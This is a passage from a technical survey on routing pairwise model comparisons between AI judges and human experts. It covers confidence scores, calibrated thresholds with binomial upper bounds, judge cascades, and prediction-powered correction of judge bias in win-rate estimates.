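Simulated annotators cut the calibration error by more than half compared with the label probability. When the researchers replaced the real ratings in the prompts with random ones, they still got about 85% of the reduction in calibration error and 78% of the gain in AUROC. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating people. Majority ratings worked nearly as well as separate ratings from each person, which helps evaluators who don't have the separate ratings. The test left out comparisons that humans had called ties, so it doesn't show how the method handles many of the closest cases.

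Later results are mixed. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with several openly available judges. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, simulated annotators had an AUROC of 0.610 on AlpacaEval, against 0.599 for the label probability. They did no better on Chatbot Arena (0.751 against 0.754), but raised AUROC from 0.554 to 0.647 on a set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

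### Learned confidence models

Jin and colleagues also trained a small neural network to estimate confidence. The judge first rates the comparison many times, with a different selection of example ratings in each prompt. The network then combines the resulting probabilities into one score, and it is trained to score right verdicts above wrong ones. With Qwen2.5-72B, the network's AUROC was 0.706 on AlpacaEval and 0.784 on Chatbot Arena, higher than any other measure they tested.

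The method needs a lot of computation and many human labels. Five examples from each of five people can form 155 selections, and the method as described runs the judge with every one. The researchers also used about 3,000 training examples for each dataset, each labeled with whether a human agreed with the judge. In an evaluation of a few thousand comparisons, training could use more human labels than routing would save. *Calibrating LLM Judges* proposes using a linear probe as the learned model, which needs less computation. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the judge's internal activations, so the evaluator needs access to them, and companies don't usually give that access for their best models.

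Learning the confidence score may also help when human agreement with a judge doesn't always rise with the judge's confidence, a problem that a good average score can conceal. Jin and colleagues found this problem with GPT-4, whether they measured its confidence with label probabilities or simulated annotators. Their learned score removed a similar problem for Llama3-8B on Chatbot Arena. The problem matters when setting a threshold, because the usual method assumes that higher confidence means fewer disagreements.

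### Judges that rarely declare ties

A tie is the clearest sign that a comparison is close, but some AI judges rarely declare one. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to judge 5,103 comparisons of answers from AI search tools. People had called 31.9% of them ties, including cases where both answers were bad, while GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% ties. It must have named a winner in at least 1,400 comparisons that people had called ties, and the results don't distinguish those verdicts from verdicts on lopsided comparisons.

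GPT-4.1 also picked the opposite winner from the human in 1,102 cases. Another automatic method, which counted the relevant facts in each answer and declared a tie if the scores were close, did so in 817. But this method agreed with people less often when they had picked a winner, so forcing the judge to declare more ties also has a drawback.

Swapping the order can reveal close comparisons that a judge doesn't report as ties. Han and Kim counted a tie whenever the two orders failed to produce the same winner, and by that rule their five judges tied on 11.6% to 22.1% of comparisons. Their figures imply that the judges called a tie in both orders only about 1% of the time or less. Nearly all the ties came from inconsistent verdicts. (Han and Kim had left out comparisons that users called ties, so a low rate of declared ties is partly what one would expect.)

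In the search-relevance study, judges called ties on 24% to 45% of pairs, and more often when the passages were closer in quality. When they named a winner, they were right at least 85% of the time. Sending every tie to a human would have worked better for these judges than using their stated confidence, which barely distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones.

### Doubt and disagreement

Low confidence can mean that the judge isn't good enough to tell which output is better, or that people disagree about it. A human expert can resolve the first kind of doubt, and sometimes a better judge can too. JEV got 96 items wrong when its confidence was below 0.6. GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, got 63 of those right, so the problem was mostly JEV's ability.

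With the second kind, there may be no answer that most experts would accept. *JudgeProfile* (2026) asked people to compare outputs on particular attributes and then to pick an overall winner. Pairs of raters agreed on 92% of the attribute judgments (1,003 of 1,087) but on only 62% of the overall winners (246 of 396). They mostly saw the same strengths and weaknesses but disagreed about which ones mattered. Better raters won't remove that disagreement, though clearer instructions about what to value might.

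A judge's low confidence doesn't show whether the judge is missing something or the comparison is close. A split vote among a panel of AI judges isn't a good substitute for a split among people either. Li, Yu and Li compared the votes of their 32 judges with how 100 people had divided on the same questions. Depending on the task, the panel's votes matched the human split only about as well as a random sample of two to four people would. To find out why a judge is unsure, an evaluator can have several experts rate a sample of the low-confidence comparisons. If the experts mostly agree, the judge was missing something, and if they don't, the comparison is close.

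A comparison that experts disagree on can still be worth sending to a human. If 60% of experts prefer A, you learn little about that comparison from one expert's vote, but across 100 similar comparisons, one vote on each would give A about 60 wins. A judge that always picked the more popular output would match the majority every time, but it would give A all 100 wins.

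## Setting the confidence threshold

Once every comparison has a confidence score, the evaluator has to choose the threshold above which the AI judge's verdict stands.

### Why the obvious rule fails

The obvious rule, setting the threshold equal to the agreement the evaluator wants, would be stricter than necessary if the judge were perfectly calibrated. Suppose an evaluator wants accepted verdicts to match the human label 85% of the time, and so accepts every verdict with a confidence of 0.85 or more. Some of those verdicts would have a higher confidence, such as 0.95, and would match 95% of the time, so the average over all accepted verdicts would be above 85%.

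In practice the rule is usually far too lenient, because AI judges tend to be overconfident. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested it with four openly available judges on MT-Bench, aiming for at most 10% disagreement with humans. The judges disagreed with the human label on 21.7% to 26.9% of all comparisons. The rule accepted 81% to 95% of their verdicts, and 18.4% to 25.1% of the accepted ones still disagreed with the human label.

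An evaluator can do better by collecting human labels for a calibration set and picking the lowest threshold at which the observed disagreement stays within the limit. This corrects for the judge's overconfidence, but the calibration set may happen to contain few of the judge's errors. Picking the lowest acceptable threshold also favors thresholds whose observed disagreement is low by chance. When Jung and colleagues tried this method with GPT-4-turbo, it met the target in only about half of their runs.

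### The calibrated rule

Jung and colleagues add a safety margin to account for sampling error. The evaluator chooses a limit, α, on how often the judge may disagree with humans, and an acceptable chance, δ, of exceeding that limit, which was 10% in their experiments. People then label a calibration set drawn at random from the same source as the comparisons the judge will decide.

For each candidate threshold, the evaluator counts n, the calibration comparisons with at least that confidence, and d, the number of those on which the judge disagrees with the human label. The observed disagreement rate is d/n. The true rate, over an endless supply of similar comparisons, could be higher, so the evaluator calculates an upper bound for it:

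upper bound = the largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ d) ≥ δ

Here Binomial(n, R) is the number of disagreements in n verdicts when each verdict has probability R of being a disagreement. The bound is the highest true disagreement rate that would still give at least a 10% chance of seeing this few disagreements or fewer.

Suppose a threshold accepts 200 calibration comparisons and the judge disagrees with the human label on 20 of them, or 10%. If the true disagreement rate were 13.3%, the evaluator would expect about 27 disagreements and would see 20 or fewer about 10% of the time. The 90% upper bound is therefore about 13%, which is within a 15% limit but above a 10% limit. To meet the 10% limit, the judge could disagree on at most 14 of the 200, or 7%. More labels bring the upper bound closer to the observed rate. With 200 disagreements in 2,000 accepted comparisons, the observed rate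 is still 10%, but the upper bound is about 11%.

Each bound has up to a 10% chance of being too low. An evaluator who tests a hundred thresholds and keeps the most lenient one that passes can have a higher chance of choosing one whose bound is too low. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing δ by the number of tests. With 100 thresholds, δ would be 0.1% for each test, and the upper bound in the example would rise from about 13% to about 18%. The threshold would then fail even the 15% limit.

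Jung and colleagues avoid that penalty with fixed-sequence testing. The evaluator starts with the strictest threshold, such as 0.999, lowers it in small steps until its upper bound exceeds the limit, and then uses the last threshold that passed.

The proof depends on the order of the tests. Testing stops at the first failure, so an evaluator can end up with too lenient a threshold only if the first threshold on the list whose true disagreement rate is above the limit passes its test. The chance of that is at most 10%, so the chance of ending up with too lenient a threshold is also at most 10%, however many thresholds are on the list.

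Starting with too high a threshold can make the procedure useless. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, at least 22 calibration comparisons must meet a threshold for it to pass a 10% limit, since 0.9 to the power of 22 is just under 0.1. If testing starts at 0.999 and only ten comparisons have at least that confidence, it stops immediately and the judge decides no comparisons. The evaluator should choose a starting threshold that enough comparisons meet, and do so before looking at the labels.

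### How well it works

Jung and colleagues tested these rules on about 5,200 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and on TL;DR, a set of human preferences between summaries. They randomly split each dataset 1,000 times, using 500 comparisons to set the thresholds and the rest to check the result. They counted a run as successful if the accepted verdicts matched the human label at least as often as the target required.

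| Rule | Chatbot Arena coverage | Runs meeting 85% target | TL;DR coverage | Runs meeting 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, no threshold | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold equal to target | 95.2% | 0.1% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, observed disagreement only | 60.9% | 54.4% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Calibrated cascade | 63.2% | 91.0% | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The calibrated rule met its target about as often as the theory guarantees, with coverage similar to that of the rule without a safety margin. The calibrated rule used three judges in sequence, while the other rules used only GPT-4-turbo, so the comparison isn't quite like for like.

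Allowing ties lowers coverage. On Auto-J, a smaller dataset in which people could call a tie, GPT-4-turbo agreed with them on only 63.2% of comparisons. The calibrated cascade met an 80% agreement target in 90.2% of runs but covered only 42.6% of comparisons. These results may be a better guide for a mixed evaluation in which experts can declare ties.

A later test with newer judges was less successful. Jin and colleagues used the same procedure with an 85% target and a cascade of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B. With simulated annotators as the confidence measure, the procedure met the target in 90.8% of runs on AlpacaEval and 90.2% on Chatbot Arena. It did so in only 73.6% of runs on TL;DR and 46.9% on HH-RLHF, a set of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. Their learned confidence score raised these rates to 79.2% on TL;DR and 51.6% on HH-RLHF, still far below 90%.

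Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to confidence scores that don't rise steadily with human agreement, but that is probably not the whole explanation. If some high-confidence verdicts are unusually bad, the testing should stop early, which reduces coverage but doesn't break the guarantee. Noise in the test sets could explain some of the failures, but hardly a success rate below one half. Evaluators would be wise to keep some labelled comparisons out of the calibration set and check the chosen threshold on them.

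### A looser guarantee

Badshah and colleagues consider the exact bound too conservative and propose a simpler condition:

disagreements ≤ α × accepted comparisons − 1

With 200 accepted comparisons and a 10% limit, this condition allows 19 disagreements, while the exact bound allows 14. The evaluator uses the most lenient threshold that meets the condition. Across four judges and three datasets, disagreement among the accepted verdicts averaged between 9.7% and 9.9%. Coverage ranged from 24.6% for the weakest judge on MT-Bench to 98.3% for a stronger judge on RewardBench.

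SCOPE's extra coverage comes from a weaker guarantee. It keeps disagreement within the limit on average over many possible calibration sets, but that average is so close to 10% that many individual calibrations exceed it. That may be acceptable to a company that recalibrates every week, but a rule that keeps disagreement within the limit nine times out of ten is more useful to someone setting one threshold for one published ranking.

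### Cascades

A cascade sends a comparison to one judge at a time, usually from the cheapest to the most expensive. If a judge's confidence reaches the threshold set for it, the cascade accepts its verdict. Otherwise the comparison goes to the next judge. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, the cascade abstains, and in a mixed evaluation the comparison goes to the experts.

The evaluator sets the first judge's threshold using the whole calibration set, then sets each later judge's threshold using only the comparisons that the earlier judges left undecided. With three judges, each gets a third of δ, or about 3.3%. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The chance that any of the three exceeds the limit is at most 10%. The stricter test reduces coverage somewhat. For 20 disagreements in 200 comparisons,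 the upper bound on the disagreement rate rises from about 13.3% to about 14.7%.

On Chatbot Arena, the small model Mistral-7B made 23.7% of the accepted decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo made 58.8%, and GPT-4-turbo made 17.5%. Jung and colleagues present this mainly as a way to save on AI costs. With an 80% target and one prompt per judge, the cascade cost 21.5% as much as running GPT-4 on everything, and a version without GPT-4 cost 12.6% as much.

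Those savings look much less attractive once people have to rate the remaining comparisons. The cheaper cascade covered 68.3% of comparisons and the other covered 77.6%, so out of every 1,000, the cheaper one would leave 317 for experts and the other 224. The extra 93 expert ratings would almost certainly cost more than the cheaper cascade saves on AI judging. For a mixed evaluation, the best cascade is usually the one that leaves the fewest comparisons for people.

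The next step in a cascade can be the same judge with more information. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), an unsure judge searches the web and tries again before it abstains. The judge was checking answers to factual questions, but the same approach might help with comparisons that depend on a fact the judge doesn't know. The researchers choose the two thresholds together by searching over many pairs, but their basic guarantee applies only to a pair fixed in advance. They therefore also report a stricter version that divides δ by the number of pairs.

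Calibration labels also take human time. If an evaluation has 10,000 comparisons and people label 500 for calibration, a judge with 63.2% coverage leaves them about 3,500 more to rate, for a total of roughly 4,000. With only 1,000 comparisons, people would rate the 500 for calibration and another 184, which saves less than a third of the work.

### What the judges leave for people

The comparisons that the cascade leaves undecided are harder for people too. Jung and colleagues had three to five people rate each of 600 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and measured the share of raters who chose the majority answer. With the target set at 90%, that share averaged 0.902 for the comparisons that the AI judges decided and 0.815 for those they left undecided.

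If three people vote at random between two outputs, the majority's average share is still 0.75. With four or five people, it is about 0.69. An average share of 0.815 is therefore not far above chance, but most people could still agree on many of the comparisons.

The judges also didn't seem to be relying on superficial similarity. The difference in length between the two outputs and the amount of wording they shared were about the same whether the judges decided a comparison or left it undecided.

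### An average can hide a bad result for one model

The guarantee covers the average over all accepted verdicts. It makes no promise about any particular model, topic or type of prompt.

A judge can meet an overall limit on disagreement with humans and still badly misrank a model. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the judge disagrees with humans on 100 of 1,000 comparisons. One model takes part in 200 of the comparisons, and in 60 of them the judge gives its opponent a win that humans would have given to the model. The model's win rate falls by 30 percentage points.

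Checking the judge against one shared calibration set wouldn't reveal this unless the evaluator broke the disagreements down by model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using the same calibration set for several models is justified only if the judge makes similar errors on each of them. Even moderate differences can distort the estimates, and they distort comparisons between models more than any single model's score.

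The same problem arises when an evaluation mixes easy and hard material. Li and colleagues set thresholds for when the commercial judge JEV should pass uncertain comparisons to a stronger AI judge. They aimed to lose no more than two percentage points of accuracy compared with using the stronger judge for everything. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, a threshold of 0.7 met that limit on 96 labelled pairs from two benchmarks. On new pairs, the combination was 0.8 points more accurate than the stronger judge alone on RewardBench, but 4.8 points less accurate on JudgeBench, which is harder. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs had come from JudgeBench.

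The researchers then simulated choosing a threshold thousands of times, with GPT-6 Astra as the stronger judge. When they relied on the observed accuracy alone, the combination lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of the simulations, however many labels they used. Adding a safety margin cut that share to about 5% with 96 labels. Setting a separate threshold for each benchmark cut it to 0.6%.

A threshold set this way can also protect an evaluation from a weak judge. Li and colleagues tried the procedure live on two new sets of pairs on which JEV did badly, using 100 labelled pairs from each. The procedure set thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, and the combination matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on both sets. But it sent 68% of the pairs in one set and 89% in the other to the stronger judge. If human experts had taken that judge's place, most of the saving would have disappeared.

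These results concern benchmarks with correct answers, with another AI as the fallback, so the numbers won't apply directly to expert preferences. The case for separate thresholds should still apply. An evaluator who ranks models on both legal memos and spreadsheets could calibrate a threshold for each, though this would require more human labels.

### When the models or the judge change

The guarantee assumes that the new comparisons come from the same source as the calibration set. That assumption may not hold for new models, because the calibration labels usually come from comparisons of older ones.

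Jung and colleagues tested this by splitting the Chatbot Arena data so that no model appeared in both the calibration and test comparisons. They again ran 1,000 random splits.

| Target agreement | Actual agreement | Coverage | Runs meeting the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

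The procedure still met its targets, although coverage at the 85% target fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. This is encouraging, but the test was mild. The researchers divided the models at random, so both groups contained models from the same period, and the questions all came from users of the same website. A new model may be better than every model in the calibration set or write in a style new to the judge, and random splits can't reproduce either situation.

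Changes in topic or prompt wording can cause the same problem. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each known type of data, monitors new inputs for signs of change, and uses a more conservative threshold when an input looks unfamiliar. In a mixed evaluation, this would send more of the unfamiliar comparisons to experts, whose labels could then help set a new threshold.

The judge can change too, since companies regularly replace their models. A threshold set for one version isn't guaranteed to work for the next, even if both have the same overall accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses a fixed set of good and flawed examples, called anchors, to check a new version. If the old and new judges disagree too often, the evaluator recalibrates.

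Checks on a small set of anchors can miss a serious problem. When the researchers repeated their checks on resampled sets of anchors, the checks showed a need for recalibration in 93% of the sets for a change of Qwen judge and in 100% for a change of Gemma judge. The new Mistral judge could barely tell good anchors from flawed ones, but the check for a degraded judge detected this in only 51% of the sets.

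### More than two outputs

In some evaluations, the judge picks the best of several outputs, which makes its confidence harder to use. With 20 candidates, the judge spreads its probability over all of them, so the winner's probability may be low only because there were many alternatives.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the decision into two steps. In the first, the judge makes a shortlist. The evaluator sets the shortlist's length by checking where the judge ranked the human favorite in each calibration example. If the human favorite was among the judge's top three in slightly more than 90% of the examples, a shortlist of three will contain the favorite in at least 90% of new cases.

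The judge then picks a winner from the shortlist, but abstains if the lead over the runner-up is too small. The evaluator sets the required lead with the same upper bound and sequence of tests that Jung and colleagues use for pairs. If the shortlist contains the human favorite 90% of the time, and the judge picks correctly from such shortlists 90% of the time, the judge's picks match the human favorite at least 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). This assumes that the shortlist doesn't become less reliable when the judge has a clearer favorite, which held in the researchers' tests.

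With ten candidates, GPT-OSS-120B picked the human favorite 54% to 60% of the time when it had to decide every case. The two-step method met the 81% target in 95% to 97% of runs and decided 64% to 72% of cases, depending on the dataset. The same confidence measure without a shortlist met the target in 72% to 79% of runs and decided 50% to 58% of cases. In a test with Qwen2.5-72B on summaries, the method without a shortlist met its target in 82% of runs with five candidates and 50% with 20, while the two-step method stayed above 90%.

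Cascades also increased coverage on the summaries, where three Qwen models used in sequence covered 78% of cases, compared with 64% for the largest one alone.

However, picking a winner from ten outputs doesn't establish the order of the other nine. An evaluator who wants a full ranking would still need more comparisons among them, or a separate guarantee for each rank.

### Choosing the target

With all these methods, the evaluator must decide how much disagreement to accept, and a small change in that limit can greatly change how many comparisons people have to rate. In the test with unseen models, raising the target agreement from 80% to 90% cut coverage from 72.1% to 31.8%, so people would have had to rate more than twice as many comparisons. In the SCOPE tests on MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-70B covered 54.3% of comparisons with a 10% limit on disagreement, but only 7.2% with a 5% limit.

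The right target also depends on how many experts label each comparison. If the calibration set has only one expert's vote per comparison, even a judge that always matches the majority of experts may be unable to reach a 90% target. Collecting several votes per comparison would reduce this problem but cost several times as much.

Another approach, which C. K. Chow described in 1970 and Li and colleagues mention as an alternative to a fixed accuracy target, is to set the threshold by the cost of errors. If p is the probability that humans agree with the verdict, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong verdict. The evaluator should accept the verdict when that is less than the cost of a human rating, which gives:

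threshold = 1 − (cost of a human rating / cost of a wrong verdict)

If an expert rating costs $50 and a wrong verdict causes $500 of harm, the threshold is 0.90. If the rating costs $5, the threshold rises to 0.99 because checking is cheap. If the rating costs $50 but experts get 10% of the comparisons wrong, sending them a comparison has an expected cost of $100, and the threshold falls to 0.80.

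This formula requires real probabilities, so an evaluator with an overconfident judge would first have to use human labels to convert the judge's scores into agreement rates.

The harm a wrong verdict does to a ranking is also hard to quantify, because it depends on the comparison. Brocai and Becker's simulations showed that errors on lopsided comparisons do the most damage, but a limit on the number of disagreements counts them the same as errors on near ties. The evaluator could give the worst errors more weight when testing thresholds, but the binomial bound works only for simple counts, so a weighted total would need a different bound and probably more labels.

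## Combining human and AI verdicts into one estimate

After routing, the evaluator has AI verdicts on the clear comparisons and human verdicts on the close ones. The evaluator can discard the AI verdicts, pool them with the human verdicts as if people had given them all, or correct them using human ratings of a random sample. Only correction reliably matches the all-human result on average, and it requires people to rate some comparisons that the judge was sure about.

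### Discarding the clear comparisons

Ranking models on the human verdicts alone keeps the judge's errors out of the result, but it can understate a model's lead if humans rate only the close comparisons. Suppose humans would prefer model A to model C in 66 of 70 clear comparisons and 17 of 30 close ones. A's true win rate is 83%, but its win rate in the close comparisons is only 57%. Using the close comparisons alone reduces the Bradley–Terry gap, the logarithm of the odds, from ln(83/17), about 1.59, to ln(17/13), about 0.27. On the usual leaderboard scale, A's lead shrinks from about 275 points to about 47.

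The distortion comes from choosing comparisons by how lopsided they are, which removes most of the evidence that A is much better. Better experts wouldn't help, because every verdict in that calculation is already correct.

Discarding the clear comparisons can reverse the ranking of models as well as shrink the gaps between them. Suppose model B beats C in 40 of 70 clear comparisons and in 20 of 30 where the outputs are close in quality. B's true win rate against C is 60%, far below A's. On the close comparisons alone it is 67%, which puts B above A because this method discards the 30 prompts on which B loses badly.

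The close comparisons show which model experts prefer when the AI judge can't tell which is better. An evaluator can report that preference separately, as long as readers won't mistake it for the overall ranking.

### Pooling human and AI verdicts

Pooling keeps every comparison but also the judge's bias. To measure that bias, let G be the judge's label for a comparison between A and C: 1 if the judge prefers A, 0 if it prefers C, and one half for a tie. Let H be the human label on the same scale. Leaving ties aside, G − H is 1 when the judge wrongly credits A with a win, −1 when it wrongly credits C, and 0 when it agrees with the humans. The pooled win rate uses G instead of H only for the comparisons the judge decides, so

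bias in A's win rate = coverage × average of (G − H) over the accepted comparisons

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) derives a more general version for systems that score some cases by one route and the rest by another. The total bias is the sum of each route's average signed error multiplied by its share of the cases. In a mixed evaluation, the human route has no error by definition, so only the judge's term remains.

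In the Chatbot Arena test by Jung and colleagues, AI judges decided 63% of comparisons with a target of 85% agreement with humans. If the judges disagree with humans on 15% of those comparisons and every error favors A, A's win rate rises by 0.63 × 0.15, or about 9.5 percentage points. If half the errors favor A and half favor C, the win rate doesn't change. The evaluator can't distinguish these cases by the agreement rate, which is 85% in both. For two equally good models, a shift of 9.5 percentage points looks like a lead of about 67 points on a leaderboard, half of Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on DSArena.

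A judge with the same error rate for two models can still distort the gap between them, because its errors don't necessarily cancel. Suppose the judge gets 15% of its accepted verdicts wrong at random, whichever model deserved to win, and humans prefer A in 90% of those comparisons. A then loses a win it deserved in 13.5% of them and gains one it didn't deserve in 1.5%. A's win rate falls by 12 points on the accepted comparisons and by about 7.6 points overall. Random errors therefore lower the win rates of strong models and raise those of weak ones.

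Crayton gives an example of uneven errors behind a good overall figure. An automatic scorer checked whether models made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. Its overall F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.916. But its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on how the prompt was worded. On 300 matched cases, the scorer reported that one wording raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt, while the reference rater put the increase at 2.3 points. (The reference rater was another language model, so this measures disagreement between two automatic raters and not error against people.)

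### Correcting the judge with random human checks

The evaluator can remove the bias by also sending people a random sample of the comparisons that the judge has decided. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, use this value for each comparison:

G + (H − G) × ξ / π

Here π is the probability of asking a human, which the evaluator sets, and ξ is 1 if the evaluator asked and 0 otherwise. The estimated win rate is the average of these values over all comparisons. This is a form of prediction-powered inference, which estimates what human raters would say on average by using many AI labels and a correction learned from a few human ones. Dividing by π is inverse-probability weighting, which generalizes the method used in the audit of rejected outputs, where each good output found in a 10% sample counted ten times.

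Suppose the judge prefers A (G = 1), humans prefer C (H = 0), and π is 0.25. Three times in four, no human rates the comparison and it counts as 1. One time in four, a human rates it and it counts as 1 + (0 − 1)/0.25, or −3. The average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0, which is the human label. In general, ξ/π averages 1, so the expression averages G + (H − G), which is H. A value of −3 is not meaningful as a verdict on one comparison, but the errors average out over many comparisons.

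The argument holds for any judge, provided the evaluator knows π for every comparison and leaves the choice to chance once π is set.

Suppose A and C are now compared 1,000 times, with 700 clear comparisons and 300 close ones. Humans would give A 660 of the clear ones and 170 of the close ones, for a true win rate of 83%. The judge gives A 690 of the clear ones, 30 too many, so pooling its verdicts with the human verdicts on the close ones gives a win rate of 86%. The evaluator now sends each clear comparison to a human with 10% probability. About 70 are sent, and on average the judge wrongly gave A 3 of them. Each of these errors counts ten times, so the correction subtracts 30 wins on average and the estimate averages 83%.

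People rate about 370 comparisons instead of 1,000, but the estimate is noisier. If those 30 errors are the only ones the judge makes, the random choice of checks adds a standard error of about 1.6 points. Checking 20% of the clear comparisons would reduce it to about 1.1 points but require another 70 ratings.

#### Why a hard threshold breaks the correction

A hard threshold sets π to 1 for comparisons below it and to 0 for those above. Below the threshold, the formula gives G + (H − G), which is the human label. Above it, the evaluator never asks a human, so the comparison contributes G whatever H is. The result is the pooled estimate, with the same bias. Reweighting cannot remove this bias, because the evaluator has no human labels for the comparisons where the judge's errors matter. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore require π to be above zero for every comparison.

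The calibration labels used to set the threshold can supply some of the missing checks. If people labeled 500 comparisons chosen at random from the evaluation's own 10,000, every comparison had at least a 5% chance of getting a human label. But those labels may slightly understate the judge's errors, because the evaluator also used them to choose the threshold. A fresh sample avoids that problem. Calibration labels from another evaluation don't help in the same way, because none of the new comparisons had a chance of being in that set.

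#### How much noise the correction adds

Angelopoulos and colleagues also give the expected squared error of the estimate. With T comparisons, it is

[Var(H) − average of (H − G)² + average of (H − G)²/π] / T

Var(H) is the variance of the human labels. If people rate everything, π is 1, the last two terms cancel, and the formula gives the ordinary error of an all-human evaluation. Otherwise, each of the judge's errors adds 1/π − 1 to the sum. An error adds 1 if the comparison had a 50% chance of reaching a human, and 49 if the chance was 2%. Confident errors therefore add the most, and the best choice of π depends on how likely such errors are, as the next section explains.

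### Limiting reliance on a poor judge

The correction removes bias from any judge, but with a poor judge it can be less precise than ignoring the judge altogether. The remedy is to multiply the judge's labels by a tuning weight, usually written λ. In the simplest case, where every comparison has the same chance of a human rating, the estimate becomes

human average + λ × (judge's average over all comparisons − judge's average over the human-rated ones)

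Because the human-rated comparisons are a random sample, the two judge averages are equal in expectation. The bracket therefore averages zero, and the estimate is right on average at any fixed weight. When the sample by chance contains too many comparisons in which the judge prefers A, the bracket is negative and lowers the estimate. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. PPI++ chooses the weight that minimizes the noise in the estimate.

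*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best weight. In the form above, this is the covariance between the human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. The evaluator estimates both from the human-rated comparisons.

Suppose an evaluation has 10,000 comparisons and people rate a random 1,000. The true win rate is 50%, there are no ties, and the judge errs equally often in each direction. The formulas then give the number of human labels that would be equally precise without any judge:

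| Judge's agreement with humans | Equivalent human labels at full weight | Best weight | Equivalent human labels at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1,562 | 0.70 | 1,789 |
| 66% | 755 | 0.32 | 1,101 |

At full weight, the judge with 66% agreement, about the rate that Sun and colleagues measured on DSArena, makes 1,000 human labels only as informative as 755 would be without the judge. The best weight avoids this loss, but the judge then helps only as much as another 101 human labels would.

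Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, used the method to estimate what share of a shopping search's top four results were relevant. With only 30 human-labeled searches, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's labels on 60,000 searches reduced it to 3.50 points, which would take about 48 human-labeled searches without them. Using 3,000 AI-labeled searches worked nearly as well as 60,000, because most of the remaining noise by then came from the human sample.

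Divekar also used 100 human labels and 8,400 AI labels to rank three versions of a live search system. The raw AI scores were too high for all three and couldn't separate them. The corrected scores produced a clear ranking, and the top version later raised daily sales by 4.07% in a live test.

Chat comparisons are harder. Chen and colleagues estimated Claude Opus 4's win rate against each of three other models, using 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes per pair and treating a random 10% of the votes as the human labels. They repeated this 1,000 times with two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. For three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the 90% confidence intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time, and their average width was 27 to 30 percentage points, compared with 35 to 44 for prediction-powered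 inference at full weight.

However, by the standard formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide. The correction made these judges safe to use, but it doesn't seem to have reduced the number of human labels needed.

### Using the judge only where it helps

A single weight averages over comparisons the AI judge handles well and those it handles badly. If their effects cancel out, the best weight is close to zero and the evaluator loses the benefit of the good verdicts. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, propose filtered prediction-powered inference, which uses the judge's verdicts only for comparisons where they seem informative.

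The filter differs from a confidence threshold because people still rate a random sample of all comparisons, rather than only those the judge is unsure about. The filter decides only which of the judge's labels enter the bracket in the PPI++ formula. The evaluator applies the same filter to the human-rated comparisons and the unrated ones, so the two judge averages still cancel in expectation and the estimate stays unbiased, though a bad filter makes it less precise.

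Xu and Sun tested the method on the win rate of GPT-4-1106-Preview, which had won 76% of 5,360 human comparisons on Chatbot Arena, excluding ties. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human on 72% of them, less than the 76% a rater would have reached by always picking GPT-4-1106-Preview. The correlation between the human and AI labels was 0.18. PPI++ can reduce the variance by at most the square of the correlation, which here is about 3%.

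The researchers built the filter by training simple classifiers to predict, from the text of a prompt and its two answers, whether GPT-5.2 would agree with the human. They compared the methods using 100 to 500 human labels and 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons without human labels. The filtered estimate had the lowest average squared error in every setting, while PPI++ barely improved on the human labels alone. Training such a filter also takes human labels, so in a small evaluation it might need as many as it saves.

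### Correcting by the judge's error rates

Another approach is to measure how often the judge errs in each direction and then solve for the true win rate. Epidemiologists use the same method, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For model A, the judge's sensitivity is the share of A's human wins that the judge also gives to A. Its specificity is the share of A's human losses that the judge also counts as losses. Then

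corrected win rate = (judge's win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.7 and A's true win rate is 50%. The judge gives A 90% of the comparisons it should win and 30% of those it should lose, for a win rate of 0.45 + 0.15, or 60%. The correction gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1), which is 50%.

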